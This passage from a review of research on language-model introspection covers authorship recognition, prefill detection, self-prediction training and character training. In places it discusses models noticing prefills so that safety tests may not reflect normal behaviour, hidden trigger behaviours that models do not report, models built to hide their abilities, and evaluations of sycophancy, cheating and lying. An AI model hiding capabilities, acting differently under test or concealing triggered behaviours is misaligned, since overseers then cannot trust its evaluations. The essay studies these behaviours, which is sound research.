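| Poet | Dragon | 0.18 |

On average, personas gave "Me" a probability of 0.78 for their own text, and no other reader gave "Me" a higher probability for a persona's text than that persona did. The same network wrote every summary, so these differences must depend on the character it is playing rather than on recognising the network. The default Assistant gave "Me" a slightly higher probability for the librarian's text than for its own.

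For personas similar to the Assistant, such as the professor, low entropy on a text was a fairly good predictor of a claim. For distinctive ones such as the pirate, a better predictor was how much lower the persona's entropy was than the Assistant's on the same text:

$$\Delta H_A = H_{\text{Assistant}}(\text{text}) - H_{\text{reader}}(\text{text})$$

Suppose Llama's average entropy on a text is 1.6 nats as the Assistant and 1.1 nats as a pirate. The 0.5-nat difference makes the pirate more likely to claim to have written it. G. tried replacing the Assistant in this formula with each of the 22 other personas. The Assistant was among the three best choices for seven of the eight most distinctive readers, but it was a poor choice for readers that resembled it.

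G. suggests that Llama compares the hypothesis that its current persona wrote the text with the hypothesis that the default Assistant did. On this view, post-training gives the Assistant a special status even when the model is playing someone else. A simpler explanation is that colourful personas claim any text that doesn't sound like an assistant. That would explain why the pirate claims the dragon's text, but not why the dragon tends not to claim the pirate's. The evidence for the comparison with the Assistant is correlational and comes from one model. A rule based on this comparison predicted the claims of new readers only moderately well (a correlation of 0.47).

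### Detecting words that someone else inserted

The question of authorship can also arise within a model's own reply, because researchers often "prefill" a reply by writing its first words and letting the model continue. If the model can tell that it didn't write those words, safety tests that use prefills may not show how it would normally behave.

The haggis experiment in the previous section indicated that post-trained Llama largely settles on a topic before it writes the first word, so a prefill can conflict with what it was going to say. G. and Lindsey used the same questions to test whether Llama could report a prefill. They told it that there was a 50% chance of a prefill and asked it to answer the question, examine its answer and judge whether it had been prefilled. In the five topic areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, Llama gave the answer "prefilled" a probability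 of 0.56 to 0.99.

To find out what the verdict depends on, they altered Llama's record of the question. As a model processes text, it stores information about each token in a cache, which it consults when processing later tokens. The experiment worked like this:

1. Llama gets the open request to think of a food, and its reply begins with the inserted words "Haggis is". It normally reports a prefill.
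2. The researchers separately run the request to describe haggis and save the cache entries for that request.
3. After Llama has finished its answer, but before it gives a verdict, they replace the cache entries for the open request with the saved ones.
4. Llama now reports no prefill.

With this change, the probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four of the five topic areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In the reverse case, where Llama had freely chosen a different food, switching its record to the haggis request could make it report a prefill that had never happened. The researchers could produce such false reports in all eight topic areas, though the best time to make the switch varied.

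G. and Lindsey interpret this as a comparison between the reply and a stored intention. However, the substituted entries also contain the haggis request. Anyone who believed that the user had asked about haggis would find "Haggis is" a natural opening and would be suspicious of a reply about pizza. The experiment shows that Llama checks its reply against its record of the question. It doesn't separate what Llama planned to say from what the user asked.

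An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* comes closer to separating them, because it leaves the question unchanged. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as Claude Opus 4.1's reply, and in the next turn Claude called it an accident. He then repeated the test but added a vector representing bread to Claude's activations from before the reply. Claude then accepted the word as intentional and explained why it had said it. So Claude's answer depends on its earlier internal state as well as the visible text. The added vector might still work by making bread seem relevant to the conversation, rather than by imitating a plan to say it.

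#### A separate pathway from the entropy effect

An unexpected opening raises a model's output entropy, so the model might be using its own uncertainty to detect prefills. G. and Lindsey tested this by splitting the effect of the cache replacement into a part along the directions in Llama's activations that represent entropy and surprise, and a remainder. Applying only the entropy and surprise part left the verdict unchanged, while applying the remainder had the full effect. Llama's explicit prefill reports therefore seem to use a different pathway from the one that lowers its entropy on its own text.

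Entropy may still affect other authorship judgements. When G. steered Llama along a direction related to entropy, the probability that it labelled a summary as its own ranged from about 0.05 to 0.99, whether Llama or a person had written it. Most of the effect came from steering the instructions before the summary. Steering only the summary never made Llama label human text as its own. This suggests the signal affects how readily Llama outputs "Me" more than how it evaluates the text.

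#### Prefills in larger models

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice prefills, which are text inserted into their output, using harmless preferences such as indie or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings, then inserted text arguing for the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and raised no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68%. With the most helpful prompt, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

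Claude often returned to its original preference without reporting an insertion. Returning to the preference and detecting the insertion seem to depend on different cues. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Claude models detected it much more often but weren't consistently more likely to return to their own preference. Inserting reasoning that argued against the model's preference had a larger effect on whether the model returned to that preference than on whether it noticed the insertion.

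In longer transcripts of coding work, some models were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones, much as other models claim the better of two texts. Claude Opus 4.5 also mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added to another model's messages, and removing the tags substantially changed its answers about authorship. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the transcripts, including most of its own successful attempts.

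To control for such differences, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same conversations, some with a replaced assistant turn. Several models performed well above chance when asked about the replacement. When asked only to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned it, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

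## Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Researchers can ask a model to predict what it would write. They can train it to do this by recording its replies to many questions, then fine-tuning it to answer questions about those replies. This training improves a model's predictions about itself, but another model trained on the same records often predicts the first model's behaviour just as well.

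### Predicting properties of a single answer

Binder and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2024. In one example, a business owner asks a model whether to charge customers for software updates and offers it two options. The researchers recorded the model's choice, then asked the model whether it would have chosen the more wealth-seeking option if it had received this question. They fine-tuned the model on many such hypothetical questions about its short answers and tested it on new questions.

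They also fine-tuned a second model on the first model's records, so that it could predict the first model's behaviour from the same evidence. After training, Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time.

Next, the researchers took GPT-4o, which had already learned to predict itself, and fine-tuned it to answer ordinary questions differently, without any new training on predictions. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had merely memorised facts about its past answers should have matched its old behaviour more often.

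Binder and colleagues found this advantage on simple tasks but couldn't elicit it on more complex ones. The training also didn't generalise to tasks very different from the training examples.

Researchers also dispute what the advantage means. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey describes an objection from other researchers, who found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves. Suppose a model predicts a very different model with 30% accuracy, a close relative with 45%, and itself with 48%. The last result might only continue the trend, since nothing is more similar to a model than itself. The researchers found no advantage beyond what similarity would explain.

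Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to a model's access to its own learned abstractions. He doesn't think this advantage shows that a model has any explicit awareness of how it processes information. On this reading, Binder and colleagues' result is evidence only of the modest kind of privileged access in the earlier "Canberra" example, where a model works out its answer and inspects it.

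*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies the same kind of comparison to sampling temperature. Four models wrote sentences at low or high temperatures and judged which setting had produced them, and then other models judged the same sentences. Temperature is a difficult choice for this test because software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities. A model therefore has to infer the temperature from the words it wrote, which the other models can also read.

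### Self-reports and general knowledge about AI assistants

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models know their general tendencies. They used nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, discrimination, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models, and ran each frontier model with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve model entries.

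Each evaluation covers many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when the user disagreed. They then correlated the measured rates with the predicted ones. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means they don't track it at all.

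| Information provided | Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) | +0.28 |
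| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | +0.35 |
| None | Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 |

With the exact items, asking about AI agents in general instead of the model itself didn't significantly change accuracy. The outside analyst predicted a model's behaviour from its record better than the model did.

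Predicting a model's behaviour from the average of other models' answers about themselves tests whether those answers are interchangeable. This average did better than the model's own answers partly because averaging several noisy answers gives a steadier forecast than using one. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. In that comparison, a model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour.

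These low correlations would mean little if the models all behaved alike or if the measurements were very noisy. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, $c$, the correlation that a perfect predictor would achieve given the measurement error. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, the share of reliable variation specific to that model is

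$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

For example, the share is 75% when $r_{\text{pool}}$ = 0.4 and $c$ = 0.8. It was only about 4% for accuracy across academic subjects, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, but about 97% for some tests of whether agents follow policies. A self-model had plenty to capture in those tests, but behaviour in them was also harder to predict because the model saw only the start of a long interaction.

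A model asked about "AI agents in general" might still imagine itself in the situation. To check this, the researchers wrote versions of the instructions that never addressed the model as "you". With the exact items, the correlation was +0.37 for questions about the model and +0.38 for questions about agents in general. This doesn't entirely rule out that the model imagined itself, because the items stayed the same and it could still work out its own answer to each one.

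A preliminary test on academic subjects showed some signs of this. When models were asked to predict the behaviour of another, named model, their predictions fitted their own behaviour (+0.28) slightly better than the named model's (+0.21). However, a related advantage for self-predictions on the same evaluation mostly disappeared in the final test data.

When a high rate was undesirable, models also gave themselves lower rates than they gave AI agents in general, by 0.15 on average when they saw only a description and by 0.09 when they saw the items. Models seem to answer "would you" with a statement of policy. In one version of the test, 72% of their individual answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about agents in general.

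Frontier models were not clearly better at self-report than smaller models. The estimated difference was +0.02 (95% interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a small improvement remains possible. The study also cannot fully distinguish a model that lacks knowledge of its tendencies from one that has this knowledge but withholds it.

Little evidence of privileged access remains. After subtracting what other models' behaviour predicted, the model's self-predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with its behaviour. That could reflect self-knowledge, or just a good reading of the items that the average of the other models missed.

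### Why training moves its own target

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether training on measurements can provide the missing self-knowledge. They fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. In a typical training example, the model sees several questions of one kind and must predict how many out of 100 such questions it would answer "yes" to. The label is the model's measured rate, such as 83.

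The difficulty is that the training also changes how often the model says "yes". If $M_0$ is the original model, one round of training is

$$G(M) = \text{finetune}(M_0, \text{behaviour}(M))$$

The first round of training produces $M_1 = G(M_0)$, which has learned to describe $M_0$. For the trained model to describe itself accurately, training would have to reach a fixed point, $M^* = G(M^*)$, where the labels describe the model that results from training on them.

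Suppose $M_0$ says "yes" 70% of the time, and training it to report "70" lowers the rate to 60%. Developers could go back to $M_0$ and train it on the label 60, which might produce a rate of 59%. The label 59 might then produce 58.9%, very close to a fixed point, where the label and the rate match. The process converges in this example because changing the label by 10 points changes the rate by only 1 point. If it changed the rate by more than 10 points, the gap between the label and the rate could grow each round.

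Blandfort and Pawar ran one round. They checked the result by measuring yes-bias, which is how much more often a model endorses a trait when doing so means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". Models differ a great deal on this measure. A model that endorses the trait 80% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second has a yes-bias of 15 points. Blandfort and Pawar tested the trained models on 40 categories of questions held out of training.

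| Model | Change in yes-bias from training | Self-prediction before training | Self-prediction after training | Match with the old behaviour used as labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.269 | +0.463 | +0.934 | +0.736 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.051 | +0.761 | +0.949 | +0.942 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.117 | +0.762 | +0.851 | +0.949 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.042 | −0.173 | +0.719 | +0.713 |

Gemma's yes-bias moved by about 5 percentage points, so it nearly reached a fixed point in one round. Llama's moved by about 27 points, and Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained Llama partly describes the model it was before training.

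The published correlations don't fit that conclusion very well. If "self-prediction after training" refers to behaviour measured again after training, as the paper's discussion suggests, Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. Only Qwen, of the four models, clearly shows the opposite pattern. So when a model's behaviour drifts, its predictions don't always keep matching the old behaviour.

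Drift can also inflate measures of a model's self-knowledge. After this training, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour on DiscrimEval, a test of demographic bias, rose by 0.408. But the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Gemma's behaviour, by 0.119, because the training had made Gemma more typical. Subtracting that increase leaves a gain of 0.289 specific to Gemma. The same calculation for Llama gives 0.218 − 0.126 = 0.092. So the training probably taught the models something about themselves, but it produced no consistent gain on sycophancy or academic accuracy.

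### Single answers and general tendencies

Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on 30,000 questions in the style of Binder and colleagues, where each label describes one reply to one prompt. Llama's accuracy on new categories of question rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, compared with 43.2% for always giving the most common answer. Qwen3-30B improved from 34.2% to 70.2%, and the other two models improved less.

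Training barely changed Llama's knowledge of its general tendencies. The correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across evaluations went from +0.18 to +0.19, while the correlation for predictions from the exact items went from +0.45 to +0.50. A model can therefore become much better at predicting its answer to a particular prompt without learning much about how it tends to behave. A second model might have gained as much from the same 30,000 examples, so the rise to 73.6% isn't by itself evidence of privileged access.

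Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis for why a model could have one of these abilities without the other. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the answer it will give, so training only has to connect that information to the prediction. A tendency such as "I give in to 30% of objections" is a fact about many separate prompts. It follows from the model's weights, but the activations for any one prompt needn't represent it. Training might then only teach the model to associate a type of question with a number, which would explain why the gains are narrow.

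They suggest several ways to test this. If the difficulty is in combining many answers, a model should estimate a rate less accurately when it sees all the items at once than when it predicts its answer to each item and the researchers average the predictions. Another test would have the model write out its answer before predicting, to see whether it can simulate itself but normally doesn't. The most direct test would be to look for the model's rates in its activations. If a simple classifier could recover them, the information would be present and the model would be failing to report it. For now the hypothesis fits the results of one study, whose nine evaluations also differ in length and in how harmful the tested behaviour is.

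### Predictions that follow changes in behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found conditions in which outdated labels do less harm than the moving-target problem would suggest. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its response would change if a particular part of the prompt were missing, such as a hint about the answer. The labels came from the original model and stayed the same throughout training. The team added a penalty for changes in the model's ordinary behaviour, so the training minimised

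$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_M(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{M_0} \,\|\, p_M)\big]$$

The first term trains the model $M$ to give the correct explanation $e$ in reply to a question $q$. The second term measures how much $M$'s responses to ordinary prompts differ from those of the original model $M_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

Behaviour still changed somewhat, so the old label and the new behaviour sometimes disagreed. In those cases, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for judgements of people's conduct and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

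Guo and colleagues tested how accurate the labels had to be by generating new ones throughout training and making a chosen share of them wrong. The model's explanations tracked its current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels were right, but not at 60%. Yet when they used labels from Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than the labels. The results may differ because the wrong labels in the first test were random, while Llama's disagreements with Qwen were not. Qwen was less accurate about itself after training on Llama's labels, with 69% of its explanations correct, compared with 88% after training on its own.

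In another test, the team trained Qwen to answer nonsense questions that it couldn't have seen before. Qwen received no explanations for these questions, but 90.5% of the time it correctly described how a hint affected its answers. A version not trained on the nonsense questions predicted these effects only at chance. Like the behaviour-change test by Binder and colleagues, this is strong evidence that the model wasn't relying on a memorised list of old answers.

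The model may not have learned general facts about itself. The question contains the whole original prompt, so the model may work out its answer with and without the hint and compare the two. Guo and colleagues found some support for this when they copied activations between prompts. The changes that most affected the model's behaviour also tended to affect its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. The model still has a useful form of privileged access to particular answers, but each model learned only one kind of task, so it is unclear how far the effect generalises.

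### Benchmarks of self-prediction

Models without special training are often bad at predicting themselves. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked 15 models to list five words they associated with a given word. In a separate session, each model had to say which words from a set of options it had listed. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63% of the time. Ezra and colleagues treat 50% as chance, but most of the options weren't on the models' lists, so always answering "no" would have scored above 50%. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted whether it would answer a request only 32% of the time. Most models erred by predicting that they wouldn't answer and then answering.

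In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang deal with the baseline problem by reporting a skill score, which is the model's score minus the score of a simple rule based only on how often the model does something. If an edit to a prompt changes a model's answer 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time. A model that predicts correctly 90% of the time would have a skill of −0.05.

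Their benchmark has nine types of question. In some, the model predicts whether an edit would change its answer, or which of three edits would be most likely to. In others, it predicts how often a feature will appear in its output, or writes an edit that would change its answer. In one case, the researchers added a short misleading statement to a simple maths problem. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, but both predicted that the statement wouldn't affect them. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would call a built-in function, but only one of five samples did. It based this estimate on how programmers usually write such a program.

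Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on examples from about 100 other datasets. Another model proposed edits to prompts, and the model being trained answered both versions to provide the labels. Average skill on the benchmark rose for all three models, and training on one type of question sometimes helped with others. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data didn't transfer reliably. Training on predictions about long conversations with simulated users improved Llama and GPT-OSS but made Qwen worse.

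Stale labels weren't a serious problem here. The researchers measured most labels once, before training, and remeasuring them during training made no significant difference. They attribute this to small updates that left most of the model's behaviour intact.

#### Training another model on the same records

The gains may not come from introspection. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama to predict each other, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did have an advantage in predicting themselves on one type of question, so the evidence is mixed, but a model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was predicting itself.

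Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with more varied behaviour in *Would this change your answer?*. They looked for odd responses to real users' prompts, edited the prompts and measured what changed. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called "randomNum" in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min" but weren't used as a maximum and a minimum. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses.

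They turned such experiments into yes/no questions and trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 of them, with labels taken from its own behaviour. They then tested it on a different kind of case, in which people asked for a judgement on someone's conduct and added their own opinion. Before training, Qwen predicted in every case that removing the opinion would change its answer. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of those where it didn't. The corresponding figures for Claude Opus 4.8, which was given only the transcripts, were 67% and 12%.

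Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access by training Qwen and Llama on equal numbers of examples about themselves and about each other. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Belinda Li and colleagues, however, had earlier found a self-prediction advantage in the same pair of models when the questions concerned only hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such an advantage may be fragile, or may need more data to appear on a broader task. A model may first have to learn its general patterns of behaviour, which another model can learn equally well.

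They also tried a penalty like the one Guo and colleagues used, which kept Qwen's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but didn't improve its predictions. So preventing drift keeps the labels accurate, but doesn't by itself give the model an advantage over an outside predictor.

More favourable evidence comes from models' explanations of their answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its own answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer. This held for every model family in the study, even when the other model was stronger. For models that reason before answering, the advantage could come from access to that reasoning, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason first.

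The comparison used only explainers from different families, so the similarity objection applies here as well. A closely related model might explain the model's answers equally well. Including such models as explainers would help to show whether the advantage is specific to a model explaining itself or shared by similar models.

### Rewarding a model for judging its own ability

Some training loops reward a model for accurately predicting what it can do. A model that writes its own exercises, for instance, learns little from ones that it always or never solves, so it would help to predict their difficulty. Without special training, the larger models that Ezra and colleagues tested ordered about 70% of question pairs correctly by difficulty, and the smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning models did no better than others. A model could also get many pairs right by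 estimating which questions are hard for everyone.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models*, made such predictions part of reinforcement learning. Their 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model writes a short program, predicts how often it will succeed in working out the program's output, and then makes several attempts. If $\mu$ is the predicted success rate and $\hat{\mu}$ the actual one, the reward for the prediction is

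$$R = 1 - |\hat{\mu} - \mu|$$

A model that predicts five successes in eight attempts and achieves three gets a reward of 0.75. The average reward rose from about 0.2 to over 0.6 in the first 50 training steps.

This improvement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it might seem. Always predicting a success rate of 50% would score at least 0.5, because no actual rate can be more than 50 percentage points away. If the actual rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, this guess would score 0.75. The initial score of 0.2 means that predictions were wrong by 80 percentage points on average, which suggests a problem with the format or the scale. The prompt asked for a difficulty from 0 to 8, with 8 the hardest, whereas the reward uses a success rate, so the model may simply have learned the direction of the scale.

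The model can also earn the reward by choosing suitable tasks. The prompt set a target difficulty of 4 or 5, and the model's success rate settled at around 60%. If it learns to write programs of fairly constant difficulty, it can make accurate predictions without being able to tell which programs it will find hard.

The loop still seems to be useful for training. With difficulty prediction, the model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 21.0% to 28.0%, compared with 22.3% for an earlier method in which a model writes its own tasks. When the model could also learn from a stronger model's solutions to 157 of its 12,800 tasks, the average reached 32.3%. Researchers could test whether the model learned anything special about its own ability by having it predict its success on programs it didn't choose, and comparing its predictions with those of a second model trained on the same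 record of attempts.

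## What models say about themselves after fine-tuning and reflection training

A model can sometimes describe its own habits without having been trained on a description of them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking gambles, that didn't name the behaviour. When asked about it afterwards, the models could often name it.

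### Naming a habit learned from examples

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reran three of these experiments on openly available models. In one, they trained Gemma-2-9B to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, over smaller guaranteed rewards. They then asked whether it preferred risk or safety, and had it rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100. All of its answers counted as accurate self-descriptions. In another, they trained Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B to write code with security flaws. When asked how secure its code was, it answered accurately 82% of the time.

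The third experiment used a game in which the model tries to make the other player say a secret word without saying it first. The trained model later identified the word, or gave clues to it, in 72% of answers when the word was "ring" and 68% when it was "spring".

In the gambling experiment, the model learns to produce only a choice between two options, and the researchers decide which is correct. The model doesn't have to write any of its training data, so self-generated data isn't necessary for this ability. The examples aren't about the model either, and they become evidence about it only because training on risky choices leads it to make risky choices.

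### How little the network has to change

These self-descriptions require only a tiny change to the network. Bozoukov and colleagues used LoRA, whose small add-on is also called an adapter. The smallest possible adapter has "rank 1". For a layer with input $x$, it adds

$$\Delta W x = b\,(a^\top x)$$

to the output, where $a$ and $b$ are lists of numbers learned in training. Since $a^\top x$ is a single number, the input determines only how much of the fixed vector $b$ the adapter adds. The team also tried steering the original model with one fixed vector, without an adapter.

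| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixed vector extracted from an adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Fixed vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The rank-1 results are for the best layer in each experiment, which makes them look slightly better than they should.

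Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, had already found the same thing for risky choices, using Gemma 3 12B. They compared the vectors an adapter added when the model read a training example with those it added when the model read an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The vectors nearly always lay along the same line. For a model trained to play safe, the words closest to this vector included "cautious" and "lowering", but also the unrelated word "clarinet". They hypothesize that the original model already represents the concept of caution, and that fine-tuning just pushes its activations toward that concept, which changes both its choices and its answers to questions about caution.

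If so, the self-model could be very thin. A model pushed toward "risk" would answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without having any record of its choices. It might give the same answer when asked what a typical user or another AI prefers. Asking this would be a good control, but Bozoukov and colleagues don't report one.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey instead argues that the risk result requires privileged access to the model's own internals, and that the steering result points to an introspective mechanism. He is right that the model's answer depends on its internal state, since the same vector changes both the behaviour and the description. But someone who had read the training examples could describe the model equally well, so this isn't privileged access in the sense of knowing something that an outside observer with the same evidence couldn't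 predict.

The vectors don't appear to encode a model's general ability to describe itself. Bozoukov and colleagues trained the same Qwen model separately on risky choices and insecure code, and the two vectors were nearly unrelated. Adding the risk vector made the model describe its code as insecure only 18% to 22% of the time, and adding the code vector made it report risk-taking only 10% to 11% of the time. These low rates also make it unlikely that the original results came from guessing between two options.

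A model can also learn habits that it does not report. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The trained model did this almost perfectly on new examples but was worse than the original model at reporting whether it had such a trigger. Betley and colleagues had better results with this test.

### Reports with more detail

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, obtained reports that one push toward a concept can't explain. They trained Qwen3 models to choose products on behalf of 100 fictional characters with random preferences. Each character rates a product by

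$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is one of the product's five attributes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p_i$ is the weight that the character gives it. Suppose a character gives noise a weight of −3 and capacity a weight of +1, and ignores everything else. A washing machine with noise 0.2 and capacity 0.3 scores −0.3, while one with noise 0.6 and capacity 0.9 scores −0.9, so the model should choose the quieter one. The training data includes the correct choices but never the weights.

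The 32-billion-parameter model learned to choose according to the characters' preferences before it could accurately report the weights implied by its choices. At an early checkpoint, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the characters' preferences, but the weights it gave when asked had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the implied ones. By a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but didn't learn to report the weights, and two of them tended to report the reverse of what their choices implied.

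Atkinson and colleagues think the location of the information matters. In the later checkpoint, the preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier in the network, which may be early enough for the model's existing machinery to put them into words. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, which made its reports markedly more accurate.

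The model has to report 500 separate weights, which is much richer than reporting a single vector. But the weights belong to characters such as Gregor Samsa, so the experiment shows that a model can report what guides its choices, but not that it attributes those preferences to itself. The correct choices came from random numbers, so the model didn't need to train on its own text here either.

### Learning from its own text, with and without labels

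*Introspection Adapters* (2026) comes closer to testing self-generated data. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of versions of a model, each with a planted behaviour, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. For most kinds of behaviour, the original model wrote the training examples itself when instructed to behave that way, and another model filtered them.

The team then asked these versions open questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. Qwen3 versions of three sizes described the planted behaviour less than 10% of the time. Training on the original model's text had changed their behaviour but mostly hadn't taught them to describe it.

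Next, Shenoy and colleagues trained a single "introspection adapter" across many of the versions, using labels like "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead." They tested it on versions it hadn't trained with. The smallest Qwen3 model now described its behaviour correctly 37.7% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter one 77.3%. The tested versions had never trained on descriptions of their own behaviour, so the information must already have been inside them, and the labels seem to have taught the adapter how to extract it.

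The low rate without the adapter is consistent with the gambling result. The question "Do you prefer risk or safety?" names the trait, but a model answering an open question has to identify the trait itself.

The adapter also works best for recent changes. When Shenoy and colleagues added a behaviour after training the adapter, it reported two such behaviours 22% and 26% of the time. It reported them only 8% and 10% of the time when the behaviour had been in the model throughout the adapter's training. False alarms are also common. The adapter reported that two models built to hide their abilities were doing so in 33.0% of answers, but it gave similar reports 15.8% of the time about comparable models that were hiding other behaviours instead.

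### Reflection in a conversation and in training

When a model comments on its own answers within a conversation, its weights stay the same and the comments affect only that conversation. If developers fine-tune the model on those comments, the comments, including any false ones, can affect every later conversation.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, describe a public version of a method that AI companies use to shape an assistant's personality. They applied it to small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 11 personas such as "sarcastic", "loving" and "misaligned". It works as follows:

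1. The researchers write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions. The small model answers the same prompts without it. DPO then trains the small model to favour the larger model's answers over its own.
3. The small model, now partly in character, writes 10,000 reflections. It answers ten prompts 1,000 times each, including requests for a biography of itself and a letter to an earlier version of itself.
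4. The small model also holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, each ten turns long. In half of them the copies can discuss anything, and in the other half the instructions invite them to reflect.
5. The researchers fine-tune the small model on all 12,000 texts.

The small model has the constitution in its instructions when it writes the reflections, but the researchers remove those instructions before training the model on the reflections. The model therefore learns to produce, without those instructions, a description that it first wrote with the constitution available. On-policy self-distillation works the same way, training a model to match a copy of itself that has extra information. Here the extra information is the constitution, which the researchers wrote before they trained the model.

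Some of the prompts also ask for things the model cannot know, such as how its beliefs changed during training, which it has no record of. In a biography, a Llama model with the "nonchalant" persona falsely claimed that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Nothing in the process checks for such errors, so they can enter the training data.

The reflections seem to make the persona more persistent. In one test, Maiya and colleagues had the original model answer a question in its normal voice, then had a trained model continue when the user wrote "Tell me more". They then used a classifier to identify the persona from the continuation. Between step 2 and the end of the full process, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) rose from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

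It isn't clear how much it mattered that the models wrote the reflections themselves. The fully trained models also had more training, and Maiya and colleagues didn't try reflections written by another model. They suggest varying the source of the reflections in future work.

#### A description that the model comes to fit

Character training mostly teaches a model a description of itself, with the aim of changing its behaviour to match. For example, "I love wordplay" may be false when the model writes it but become true after the model trains on it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar instead trained models on measurements of the models' own behaviour, and changes in that behaviour were a problem because they made the labels wrong.

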